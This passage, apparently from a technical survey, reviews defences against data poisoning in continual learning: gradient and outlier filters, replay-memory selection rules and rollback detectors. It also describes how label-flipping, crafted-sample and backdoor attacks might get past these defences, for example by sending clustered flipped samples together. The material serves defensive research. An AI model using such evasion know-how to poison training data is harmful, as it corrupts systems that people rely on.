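2. Train the spam filter on the 20 messages, once with the new message added and once without it.
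3. Compare the two filters' errors on the validation messages.
4. Repeat with five draws, and reject the new message if it does clear harm on average.

They tested it on dictionary attacks, in which the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The method caught every attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between these values separated the two kinds of message.

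That gap is wide because one attack message could contain almost 100,000 different words, and the training set had only 20 other messages. A single poisoned image in a task of 10,000 has far less influence, and its effect could easily be smaller than the random variation between two training runs. Testing each image on a tiny training set would increase its effect, but a neural network trained on 20 images is a poor predictor of how the full model will behave.

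The method failed against attacks on one particular future message, because the validation messages contained nothing similar. In continual learning, the target is an earlier task, so a validation set with clean samples of every earlier task would cover it, but continual learners usually lack such trusted data. If the defender uses the replay memory instead, poison in the memory can hide the harm or make honest samples look harmful.

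Even with clean validation data, the threshold would have to separate an attack from the ordinary forgetting that clean new samples cause. The approach is also slow. With five draws, screening 10,000 samples takes 50,000 training runs, or about 14 hours at one second each. Paudice and colleagues likewise note that it scales badly. No one seems to have tested it in continual learning, against either flipped or crafted samples.

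### Isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues' own filter, EPIC, uses gradients and needs neither trusted data nor a clean model. They found that only about 8% of the gradient-matching samples made the attack work when the network trained from scratch. During training, the gradients of these effective samples move away from those of their own class. Each starts from a different image and follows its own path, so they don't end up close to one another either. EPIC removes such isolated samples:

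1. Train the network for 10 to 30 passes over the data.
2. In each class, pick the 10 to 30% of samples whose gradients best represent those of the whole class. These are the medoids.
3. Assign every sample to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop each medoid that has no other sample assigned to it.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

To save time, the filter compares only the gradients with respect to the last layer's input. The defender chooses the share of medoids rather than a removal budget, so the number of samples removed depends on the data.

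The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for 40 passes over CIFAR-10, in which the attacker had changed 1% of the images by at most 8/255 per pixel. Success means that the network misclassified the attacker's chosen test image.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Training time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 92.5 | 0:15 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 21 | 91.9 | 2:25 |
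| Spectral signatures | 17 | 90.1 | 0:40 |
| Activation clustering | 9 | 84.2 | 0:31 |
| Noisy, shortened gradients | 2 | 70.3 | 0:16 |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7 | 90.9 | 0:22 |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 1.0 | 87.0 | 0:17 |

Spectral signatures detect poison from the directions in which the features vary most, and activation clustering groups the samples by their features. The method in the fifth row keeps all the data and limits how much each sample can affect the model. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) proposes doing this with a training algorithm originally designed to protect privacy. The method stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered accuracy by 22 points.

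EPIC also worked against larger changes. With changes limited to 16/255, as in PACOL's tests on generative replay, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases without a defence, in 10% with EPIC at 10% medoids and in none at 20% medoids. These figures come from 20 poisoned datasets.

This is the best published evidence that a gradient filter can stop crafted samples, but it comes from tests on a fixed dataset, against an attack with a different goal from PACOL's. That attack tries to get one image misclassified, and removing a few dozen effective samples can prevent this. PACOL needs many samples to push the model in a shared direction. If their gradients are similar, the samples may form a cluster, and EPIC keeps clustered samples. Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker would have to create such clusters to beat the filter, but they expect this to be difficult when the target is a single image.

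Flipped samples may get past EPIC for the same reason. Sixty 0s mislabelled as 8 have similar features and the same label, so their last-layer gradients should also be similar. The filter would then keep most of them, while a rare but correctly labelled image could be more isolated than any of them.

The warm-up is also a problem in a stream, because the network trains on the poison for at least ten passes before the filter removes anything, and by then it may have forgotten the target task. A defender could run the warm-up and the filter on a copy of the model, discard the copy and train the real model on the samples that remain. This takes more time, and it is impossible if the learner can process each sample only once.

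### Gradients that conflict with old tasks

A defender with stored samples can test more directly for forgetting. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the average gradient of the loss on stored, correctly labelled samples of an old task, and $g$ the gradient of an incoming sample. By the approximation given earlier, a small training step on the incoming sample changes the old task's loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g$. This quantity estimates the result of Reject On Negative Impact without retraining. With last-layer gradients, each sample needs only one pass through the network.

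Suppose that a model has two parameters, $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. Three honest samples and three poisoned ones arrive:

| Sample | Gradient | Product with $g_{\text{old}}$ | Cosine | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, honest | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| C, honest | (−3, 4) | −3 | −0.60 | +0.30 |
| D, flipped | (−12, 5) | −12 | −0.92 | +1.20 |
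| E, crafted by squared distance | (−8, 6) | −8 | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| F, crafted by cosine | (−1.2, 0.5) | −1.2 | −0.92 | +0.12 |

E and F imitate D imperfectly. If the filter rejects every sample with a cosine below −0.5, it removes all three poisoned samples and C. With a limit of −0.7, it keeps C. If it instead rejects every sample with a product below −5, it catches D and E but not F. Missing F matters less, since ten samples like F would do as much damage as one D.

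Such a test should detect PACOL samples because the attack imitates the gradients of flipped samples. If the average gradient of a group of crafted samples opposes $g_{\text{old}}$, the gradients of at least some of those samples must oppose it too. An attacker can avoid this only by doing less harm, at least for small training steps. This is an inference from the equations, and nobody appears to have tested the comparison as a filter against flipped or PACOL samples in continual learning.

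At the start of a new task, the model has just learned the old one and has a small loss on it, so $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. Suppose the model assigns a stored 0 a probability of 0.98 of being a 0 and 0.02 of being an 8. By the last-layer formula, the gradient has the factors $(-0.02, 0.02)$ for the correct label and $(0.98, -0.98)$ for the false label 8. The gradient for the false label points the opposite way and is 49 times as long.

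A defender may therefore do better to give the stored samples false labels, calculate the resulting gradients and search for incoming samples with similar gradients. A PACOL attacker calculates something similar. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target, so every old class needs a reference gradient for every label that the new task allows. With eight old digits and two new ones, that is 16 references. If CIFAR-100 is split into a first task of 50 classes and later tasks of ten, the last task would need 900, and some clean samples would probably match one of them by chance.

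Clean samples can conflict with old tasks. Take the clean 8 from the confidence example, to which the model gave a 0.85 probability of being a 3. Training on it lowers the model's score for 3 on images with similar features, including some real 3s. Because this 8 looks like a 3, a real 3 mislabeled as an 8 produces nearly the same gradient for that score. The gradient is scaled by the probability the model gives to 3, which is 0.85 for the clean 8 and close to 1 for the mislabeled 3.

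The difference between honest and poisoned gradients may be clearer in a group. In the table, the honest gradients average $(0, 4.3)$, so their effects on the old task cancel out, while the poisoned ones all push the same way. In real tasks, the effects of honest samples often don't cancel. If they did, learners would hardly forget. Hu and Duan proved their limit on regularisation-based defences even for streams in which all the clean tasks have the same distribution, and new classes can only make it harder to separate poisoned samples from honest ones.

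Some continual learners already use this comparison to prevent ordinary forgetting. GEM and A-GEM, as Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, describe them, project the new task's gradient so that it interferes less with old knowledge. The projection can be as simple as

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{old}} \qquad \text{if } g \cdot g_{\text{old}} < 0 .$$

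In the example, a batch of A, B, C and D has the average gradient $(-3, 4.5)$, and the projection turns it into $(0, 4.5)$. The flipped sample stays in the data, but this step no longer raises the old loss, and the learner can still learn about the new task from C. Projection may thus be a more forgiving defence than rejection, provided the stored samples are clean. A-GEM would be fairly simple to test on label-flipped and PACOL data.

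### Robust statistics under continuous training

A filter that catches most of the poison in one round of training can still fail over many rounds. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this backdoor leakage. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server. Wang and colleagues had 3% of the clients in each round add a trigger to their images of handwritten digits and change the labels. After 12,000 rounds, the backdoor's success rate approached 100% under every existing defence they tried.

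SPECTRE leaked more slowly than the other filters. It uses robust statistics, which a minority of poisoned samples can't distort much, to estimate the centre of the features and their spread in every direction. It then measures how unusual a sample is relative to that spread. Suppose the features normally vary by 3 units in one direction and 0.2 in another. A deviation of 3 units in the first direction is ordinary, but a deviation of 2 in the second is ten times the normal spread. The centroid filter would wrongly rank the first deviation as more suspicious.

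Wang and colleagues combine this filter with two models:

1. Train a main model on all the data, including the poison.
2. Once it has learned the class that the attacker wants triggered images to be assigned to, calculate the robust statistics from its features. Set the threshold so that the filter removes about one and a half times the largest expected share of malicious clients.
3. Train a second model from scratch on the filtered data, and stop early, before it can learn the backdoor from whatever poison remains.
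4. At test time, use the main model. If it predicts the attacked class, let the second model decide.
5. When the data for that class change, start a new second model.

With 15% malicious clients and SPECTRE alone, the backdoor still succeeded 99% of the time on the digits and 76% on CIFAR-10. The two-model method reduced these rates to 0.7% and 1.4%. With 45% malicious clients, the rates were 5% and 19%. In a test of drift, Wang and colleagues cut the number of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s to a tenth. The method kept 99.7% accuracy on clean images, and the backdoor succeeded 1% of the time.

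That drift is much milder than a new task, since no new class appeared and the attacked class did not change. Wang and colleagues also distinguish their problem from continual learning, because their model has to do well on current data, whereas a continual learner must also stay accurate on old data. A second model trained from scratch on the current task would not have learned the earlier tasks, so it couldn't replace a model that has forgotten them. Wang and colleagues also exclude attacks that aim to lower accuracy, the kind that matters for forgetting.

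Their proof also suggests where robust statistics would struggle. It guarantees that the filter removes most of the poison if the poisoned features are far enough from the clean ones, relative to the spread of the clean features. Flipped samples may meet this condition, but crafted samples often won't. The amount of data required also grows with the inverse cube of the poisoned share, so halving the share requires eight times as much data. At 1% poison, the guarantee therefore requires a lot of data even when the features are well separated.

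Poisoned samples that get past a filter could also affect forgetting, though nobody seems to have measured this. The centroid filter misses about 42% of flipped photographs, so an attacker who put 100 of them into each of ten tasks would get about 420 past it.

### A filter built for continual learning

Lin and colleagues' filter partly fills the gap in tested defences that Pawlak and colleagues described in 2025, at least for backdoors. Their learner sends every image through a large pretrained image model that never changes, and adds a small new network, called an expert, for each task. The filter works on the pretrained features:

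1. Mark as suspicious any sample whose label does not belong to the current task.
2. Split each remaining class into two clusters.
3. Keep the whole class if the smaller cluster has more than 35% of the samples and the class is not unusually large. Also keep any class with fewer than ten samples.
4. Otherwise, keep the more spread-out cluster and mark the tighter one as suspicious.
5. Train the new expert on the kept samples. Then give the suspicious ones corrected labels, and take back those whose gradients are consistent with what the experts have learned.

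Step 4 depends on images with the same trigger forming a tight group. Lin and colleagues report that the whole system, including a method for choosing the right expert at test time, beat strong baselines on several continual backdoor benchmarks.

Label flipping may not produce the tight group that the filter expects. False labels from the current task pass step 1. If the flipped samples labelled "bird" include both aeroplanes and cars, they may be more spread out than the real birds. If the clustering separates the two groups, step 4 would then keep the poison and mark the real birds as suspicious. With only 1% poison, the clustering may instead split the real birds into two natural groups, with flipped samples in either or both. Crafted samples share no trigger and may not form a group either.

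The filter also marks many clean samples. If a clean class of 1,000 images splits into groups of 700 and 300, the smaller group has less than 35% of the images, so the filter marks one of the groups as suspicious. If the larger group is tighter, 700 clean images go to step 5, so recovering them is essential. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) states more generally that overly aggressive filtering can harm continual learning, and that large-scale clustering may need more resources than small devices have.

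The learner's design may protect old tasks better than the filter does. Old experts stay frozen, so flipped samples in a later task can't overwrite them. To harm an old task, the attacker would have to make the system send test images to the wrong expert. The system chooses an expert by comparing a test image with stored average features for each class. Enough aeroplanes labelled "bird" could move the bird average towards aeroplanes, although 1% would move it very little.

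## Keeping mislabelled samples out of the replay memory

The neighbour and gradient filters determine whether the learner trains on a sample when it arrives. A learner with a replay memory must also select which samples to keep, and mistakes there last longer because it trains on stored samples again during every later task. Suppose the memory holds 500 images and the learner uses one stored image for every new one. In a task of 10,000 images, it trains on each new image once and on each stored image about 20 times. If a flipped sample stays in the memory for three more tasks, the learner trains on its false label about 60 times.

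The small size of the memory also helps the defender. A learner that stores 100 images per task can leave 99% of a 10,000-image task out of memory and still train on every image, so a storage rule can be far stricter than a filter that can remove only 5% of the data. A person could check 100 labels by hand, which should catch most flipped labels but not crafted samples. The published methods try to select clean samples automatically.

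### The damage from wrong stored labels

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested deliberate label flipping inside a replay memory. Their model classified recorded network traffic, with harmless traffic and seven types of attack spread over four tasks. The attacker could alter the memory but not the model, and gave every stored sample a random wrong label after each task. Final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even when the memory held only 1% of each class's training data. (That 1% is the size of the memory. The share of flipped labels was always 100%.)

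Judging by Ariffin and colleagues' figures, the model could probably still learn the current task, although they conclude that it could not. The last task's two classes make up 0.52% of the test set, so a model that recognised only those would have about the reported accuracy. The F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, averaged 0.21 across the eight classes. That also fits a model that recognises the last two classes and gets nearly everything else wrong. They call the attack easy to notice, which is true only if the defender tests the model on clean data from earlier tasks.

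The study didn't test a filter. Screening incoming data would not have helped, because the attacker altered samples already in the memory. Checksums stored where the attacker cannot reach them would reveal such changes.

Wrong labels can also arrive with the data. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) trained a learner that used reservoir sampling, which keeps a random selection of everything seen so far. On MNIST, its final accuracy was 58.6% with 20% of labels randomly wrong and 27.2% with 60% wrong. It also forgot the first task faster when more labels were wrong. Kim and colleagues suspect that the corrupted memory is responsible, but the learner also trained on wrong labels in the incoming data, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

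### Small-loss selection

Neural networks usually fit correctly labelled samples before they memorise wrong labels. A learner can therefore train for a few passes over the data and store the samples with the lowest loss. This is called small-loss selection, and it works fairly well on fixed datasets.

In a stream, a learner that uses loss to find wrong labels can easily do so too early or too late. At the start of a task, samples of new classes have a high loss whether or not their labels are right. After many passes, the model has fitted the wrong labels too, so their loss is also low. Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia measured this in their 2026 journal paper *EARL*, using Split CIFAR-10 with 40% random wrong labels. In the second task's incoming data, the difference in loss between wrongly and correctly labelled samples peaked after the first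 few passes and then shrank. Among stored samples it stayed near zero, because repeated replay had made the model memorise the errors.

A rising loss is also hard to interpret. Some replay methods favour stored samples whose loss goes up during a new task, since this usually means that the model is forgetting them. But if a sample is mislabelled, the rise may mean that the model is unlearning an error, and *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) points out that replaying such a sample can lower accuracy on clean test data.

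Small windows of data make mislabelled samples even harder to filter out. Kim and colleagues tested AUM, an existing filter that tracks the model's behaviour during training. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were randomly wrong, AUM kept only 24% of the mislabelled samples out of the memory.

### Self-purified replay

Kim and colleagues avoid the loss altogether and compare images with the same label:

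1. Collect incoming samples in a temporary buffer, which holds 300 images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.
2. When it is full, train a network on the images without their labels. The network sees two altered copies of each image, for example cropped or recoloured, and learns to give them similar features.
3. For each label, link all the samples that carry it, and weight each link by the similarity of their features.
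4. Calculate how central each sample is.
5. Fit two overlapping distributions to the centrality scores, and treat the one with the higher scores as clean. This gives each sample a probability of being clean.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on five randomly thinned versions of the links, and average the results.
7. Use this probability to decide which samples enter the memory and which leave when it is full.

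The centrality $c_v$ of a sample $v$ depends on the centrality of the samples it resembles:

$$c_v = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_u a_{vu}\,c_u ,$$

where $a_{vu}$ is the similarity of samples $v$ and $u$, with negative values set to zero, and $\lambda$ is a constant. A sample scores highly if it resembles many others that also score highly. The method assumes that the correctly labelled samples form the largest cluster under each label.

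The main network also learns without labels. Before testing, a copy of it learns to classify from the selected memory alone. A flipped label that the filter rejects therefore never affects the classifier. In most replay learners, such a label still does harm while the learner trains on the task it belongs to.

With 60% random wrong labels on MNIST, the filter raised accuracy from 43.0% to 84.8%. But on WebVision, a set of web photographs with natural labelling errors, it lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 40.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema" are too varied to form one clear cluster.

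### Selection by purity and diversity

Purity is the share of stored samples with correct labels. If a learner selects only for purity, it tends to keep easy, similar images. Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, therefore combine the loss with a measure of similarity. For a sample $x$ with label $y$, the score is

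$$S(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,y) + \frac{\alpha}{|M_y|}\sum_{x' \in M_y}\cos\bigl(f_y(x), f_y(x')\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $M_y$ contains the stored samples with label $y$, and $f_y$ keeps only the features that matter most for that class. When a new sample arrives, the learner adds it to the memory and then drops the sample with the highest score. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 when the average loss of the current batch is at most 1, and smaller when the loss is higher.

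The two terms can work against each other, because a mislabelled image looks different from the others with its label and so counts as diverse. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a correctly labelled bird with a loss of 0.2 and an average similarity of 0.9 scores 0.55. An aeroplane labelled "bird" with a loss of 3 and an average similarity of 0.1 scores 1.55, so the learner drops it first. But if the model has already memorised the false label and the aeroplane's loss has fallen to 0.1, the aeroplane scores only 0.10 and the learner drops the bird instead.

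The balance is sensitive to $\alpha$ in practice too. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random wrong labels, purity stayed above 95% for fixed values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5 but fell below 50% at 0.6, and accuracy dropped from 60.5% to 29.5%. With 60% wrong labels, purity had already fallen to about 70% at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Bang and colleagues then sort the stored samples again during training. They keep the labels that look correct, replace those for which the model predicts a different label with high confidence, and train on the remaining images without labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the selection rule alone raised accuracy from 39.2% to 55.4%, and adding this step raised it to 59.2%.

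In Bang and colleagues' main tests, the tasks share classes and no new class arrives, so samples of a new task rarely start with a very high loss. Their method also did well in one test with separate classes, reaching 60.9% accuracy against 43.0% for self-purified replay at 40% noise. Millunzi and colleagues measured only 17.5% for it on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images and 40% noise, while Bang and colleagues reported 33.4%. Millunzi and colleagues used ten tasks with separate classes and made 50 passes over each, which gives a network much more time to memorise wrong labels.

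### Pausing replay to expose errors

EARL extends the Modena group's earlier conference paper, *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024). It relies on the observation that networks tend to forget memorised errors faster than correctly labelled samples. The learner alternates between two kinds of pass over the current task:

1. Train for one pass with replay switched on, and save the model.
2. Train for one pass on the new data alone. The model starts to forget the stored samples, and the loss of the mislabelled ones rises faster.
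3. During this second pass, update the memory. In each batch, reject a fixed share of samples with the highest loss as candidates for storage.
4. To make room, remove mainly high-loss samples of the current task, whose labels are still in doubt, or low-loss samples of past tasks.
5. Restore the saved model and return to step 1.

In step 4, Millunzi and colleagues trust the labels of samples kept from an earlier task, so they keep the difficult, high-loss ones for diversity. The printed formula does the opposite and removes high-loss past samples first. It gives each past sample a score equal to its negative loss, then divides by the sum of these scores, which cancels the minus signs. The last lines of the appendix also reverse the rule, so the sign is worth checking in any implementation.

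On CIFAR-100 with 40% random wrong labels and 2,000 stored images, EARL raised the accuracy of ER-ACE, an existing replay method, from 22.2% to 40.4%. Most of this gain came from strictly limiting which samples were stored. When the learner rejected no high-loss samples, accuracy was 27.0% and 65% of the stored samples had correct labels. Rejecting three quarters of each batch raised that share to 98%.

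The method also worked on text. In a sequence of six language tasks with 40% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 63.0%, and purity from 64% to 90%. The gains were smaller when the errors were less random. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 38.5%. With labels from CLIP, a pretrained image model that got 35% of them wrong, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 41.0%.

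The table gives final accuracy in per cent without and with each selection rule, when wrong labels are assigned at random. The figures for Bang and colleagues leave out their extra training step.

| Method, benchmark and memory size | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | Purity at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, MNIST, 300 | 81.5 / 85.4 | 69.2 / 86.7 | 43.0 / 84.8 | about 99 |
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 500 | 40.1 / 43.9 | 31.4 / 43.0 | 22.4 / 40.0 | about 88 |
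| Bang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 500 | 54.5 / 61.8 | 39.2 / 55.4 | 28.7 / 46.9 | over 95 |
| Bang and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 29.4 / 33.1 | 19.3 / 26.8 | 10.5 / 18.6 | – |
| Millunzi and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 31.1 / 44.3 | 22.2 / 40.4 | 11.7 / 26.3 | 98 |

The purity figures for Kim and colleagues are derived from the share of wrong labels that their filter kept out, which was 96.5% on MNIST and 70.5% on CIFAR-10. The rows can't be ranked against each other because the learners and task sequences differ.

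### Random errors and deliberate flips

A label-flipping attack differs from these tests in several ways, including the share of wrong labels. The tests mostly used 20 to 60%, while 1% was often enough to do serious harm in the PACOL experiments. EARL's benefit shrinks as errors become rarer. It added 4.2 points at 10% noise and about one point at 5%, but lost a quarter of a point on clean labels. These figures are averages over all tasks, so they can hide damage to a single task.

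Random errors are also scattered across classes. In CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, the wrong images labelled "bird" come from nine other classes, each making up about 4% of all the images with that label. These wrong images have little in common and don't reinforce one another. An attacker takes all the flipped samples from one or two old classes, so those samples can form a group.

Results on errors with a pattern give some idea of how much this matters. All three teams also tested swaps between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. With 40% wrong labels, accuracy without and with the rule was as follows:

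| Method and benchmark | Random errors | Swaps between similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 / 43.0 | 43.2 / 43.9 |
| Bang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.2 / 55.4 | 40.0 / 46.4 |
| Millunzi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 22.2 / 40.4 | 20.9 / 30.3 |

Every method gained less from its rule when the errors followed a pattern. Kim and colleagues' method gained less partly because the swaps did little harm to begin with. The other two learners started from about the same accuracy with both kinds of error, and their gains fell by half or more. But swaps between similar classes aren't an attack either. A cat labelled "dog" is hard to spot because the two look alike, whereas an aeroplane labelled "bird" should be easier to find.

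Self-purified replay might therefore do well against flipped samples that arrive evenly. With 1% poison, a buffer of 500 images would contain about five of them, too few to outweigh the correct cluster. But an attacker who controls the order of the data could send 100 flipped samples together. Suppose these are very similar aeroplanes, all labelled "bird", and the other 400 images in the buffer are half birds and half cats. The aeroplanes have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the birds have a similarity of 0.4 to one another, and the aeroplanes have no similarity to the birds. The strength of each group is roughly its size times its similarity, which gives $100 \times 0.9 = 90$ for the aeroplanes and $200 \times 0.4 = 80$ for the birds. Nearly all the centrality would go to the aeroplanes, and the filter would store them as the clean examples of birds. Shuffling the whole task before it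 enters the buffer would prevent this, if the learner can wait for all the data to arrive.

EARL should reject many flipped samples early in a task, when the model still recognises the old class and gives the false label a high loss. The pause in replay could then help the attacker. The pause is based on a theorem about a model that first learns some wrong labels and then corrects them by training on clean data. In a poisoned task, the new data include the flipped samples, so the model keeps learning their false labels during the pause. The correctly labelled images of the old class are in the memory, which the learner isn't using. The loss could therefore rise for a correctly labelled aeroplane and fall for an aeroplane labelled "bird".

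Millunzi and colleagues also found that networks forget label errors that follow a pattern more slowly than random ones. In a separate experiment, networks took about 16 passes over new data to forget random wrong labels and about 39 to forget CLIP's mistakes. If a sample with a flipped label survives its first task, EARL treats the label as trustworthy, and the intended rule for past samples favours keeping the sample because its loss is high.

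Nobody appears to have tested any of these selection rules against samples whose labels were flipped to erase one old task. Tests of the newer methods still use ordinary label noise. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence* improved three replay methods under moderate and high noise, but its wrong labels were random, at rates of 20, 40 and 60%. *ErrorEraser* (2025) estimates data density to find likely wrong labels, then tries to erase what the model learned from them. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) chooses samples that cover the dense regions of each class in the features of a frozen pretrained model. Poison in the stream can't distort those features, and a new task's high loss doesn't affect the choice, but *CARES* could still treat a compact group of flipped samples as a dense region to cover.

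*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that attackers can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping them at random, so results on random noise may be too optimistic. Lin and colleagues (2026) did test their backdoor filter on deliberately poisoned samples. Without the filter, the model put 27.5% of test images containing the trigger in the attacker's class. Filtering by clustering the features reduced this to 0.14%. But that result depends on the poisoned samples sharing a trigger, which samples with flipped labels don't have.

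### Correctly labelled poison in the memory

These results are even less informative about crafted samples, which have correct labels. Purity counts a stored sample as clean if its label is correct, so a memory filled entirely with crafted samples would have a purity of 100%. Correcting labels would not help against them either.

Small-loss selection could catch a crafted sample only if the alteration raised its loss. This is more likely with squared-distance matching than with cosine matching, because squared-distance matching also copies the length of a flipped sample's gradient. The similarity rules, like the outlier filters, have difficulty with crafted samples because a crafted image of a bird still looks like a bird.

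Storage might also make crafted samples less harmful. PACOL optimises them for the parameters the model is likely to have during the poisoned task. By later tasks, the parameters have changed, and a stored crafted picture of a bird may act much like any other slightly noisy picture of a bird. It might even help the model remember birds. The PACOL experiments did not test this, because they covered regularisation methods and generative replay, neither of which stores real samples. A simple test would be to put crafted samples in a replay memory and check after each later task whether their gradients still resemble those of label-flipped samples.

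## Testing whole tasks and rolling the model back

The filters and storage rules described so far look for a few bad samples among many good ones, which doesn't work when most of a task is poisoned. If an attacker has altered every image, a filter that can remove only 5% of the samples will catch at most 5% of the poison, and its estimate of what is normal will be based on altered images.

A defender in this position has to judge the task as a whole. One way is to save the model, train it on the task and check the result for signs of poisoning. If there are any, the defender restores the saved weights, a step called rollback. Pawlak et al. and Hu and Duan have each built a detector for this purpose. Both caught most of the poisoned tasks in their tests, but the attackers had altered those tasks heavily.

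### Corrupting a whole task

In the single-supplier attack of Pawlak and colleagues, the supplier applies a standard corruption to the images of one task, such as Gaussian blur, added noise, lower contrast or heavy JPEG compression. The labels stay correct, and the attack needs no optimisation. A dirty camera lens could have much the same effect by accident, so a test for corrupted tasks would be useful even without an attacker.

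The table gives the final accuracy (%) of a Learning without Forgetting (LwF) learner on Split CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. The supplier corrupts the fourth of the six tasks, which has ten classes, with either blur alone or a mix of five corruptions. The accuracy on earlier tasks can be calculated from the other columns to within about 0.1 points, because the overall accuracy is the simple average of the accuracies on the six tasks.

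| Corruption of the fourth task | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| Blur, all ten classes | 17.3 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| Blur, five classes | 23.5 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |
| Five corruptions, all ten classes | 27.4 | 28.7 | 66.1 | 40.5 |
| Five corruptions, five classes | 27.1 | 47.3 | 65.3 | 43.2 |

Blurring all ten classes lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by about 13 points, more than two fifths of what the learner would otherwise have kept. Blurring only five classes harmed earlier tasks less but later ones more, lowering accuracy on later tasks by 7.4 points instead of 1.1. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the network learns to separate blurred from sharp images instead of learning what the images show, and that this makes later learning harder. In a CIFAR-10 run with one of a task's two classes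 blurred, the final model almost never predicted the blurred class and predicted the sharp one far too often.

The same corruption did much less damage when the network trained on all 100 classes at once. Accuracy on the ten blurred classes fell from 71.3% to 1.0%, but accuracy on the other 90 did not fall. The network had probably learned that a blurred image belongs to one of those ten classes, so it rarely assigned a sharp test image to them. In the continual learner's fourth task, by contrast, every image was blurred, so there were no sharp images to help preserve what the network had learned earlier.

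The result also holds for somewhat larger photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images, blurring all 20 classes of one task lowered LwF's overall accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%. On Split CIFAR-100, an elastic weight consolidation (EWC) learner lost only one point overall, from 33.9% to 32.9%, but it retained little of its earlier tasks even without an attack.

The attack has to corrupt nearly every image in a class to do much harm. When Pawlak and colleagues corrupted 80% of the images in five classes instead of all of them, the attack was much weaker. When they corrupted less than about 90% of the images in each affected class, the loss was negligible even at the strongest setting. A defender may be able to weaken the attack by combining images of each class from two or more suppliers before training. Pawlak and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that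 keeping a fifth of the images in each class clean would remove much of the harm.

### Why a held-out part of the task doesn't help

A defender would normally set aside part of the new data and check the model's accuracy on it. If an attacker has blurred every image in the task, the set-aside images are blurred too, and the model has just learned to classify blurred images. Pawlak and colleagues found reasonable accuracy on such validation sets after every type of attack, but much lower accuracy on clean test images. On Tiny ImageNet, blurring the whole task cut accuracy on its clean test images from 75.8% to 43.5%, measured right after training. The defender has no clean test images of the new classes and doesn't know beforehand how accurate the model should be on them.

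A clean replay memory protects much better. Pawlak and colleagues repeated the Split CIFAR-100 experiment with a learner that stored 2,000 images and had no other protection against forgetting. Blurring all ten classes lowered its overall accuracy from 47.4% to 40.6%, but the whole loss came from the poisoned task, where accuracy dropped from 42.9% to zero. Accuracy on earlier and later tasks stayed the same or rose slightly. The stored images had about the same effect as training on all classes at once.

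This protection depends on the stored images being clean. Pawlak and colleagues call that guarantee unrealistic, since it holds only because their attacker poisons a single task. An attacker who had already poisoned an earlier task could have left poisoned samples in the memory.

### Comparing activations before and after training

For learners without a memory, Pawlak and colleagues propose the following test:

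1. Save the weights before the new task.
2. Train the model on the task.
3. Run the task's images through the saved model and the trained one. For each layer, average the activations over all the images.
4. Measure the distance between the two averages in each layer.
5. Add up the distances from the first layer to the last, and draw the running total as a line on a graph. Measure the angle between the horizontal and a straight line from its first point to its last.
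6. If the angle is larger than a threshold, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

Write $\bar a_l$ for the average activations in layer $l$, and $L$ for the number of layers. If the graph has one unit of width per layer, the distances and the angle $\beta$ are

$$v_l = \bigl\|\bar a_l^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_l^{\,\text{before}}\bigr\|_2, \qquad \tan\beta = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L} v_l .$$

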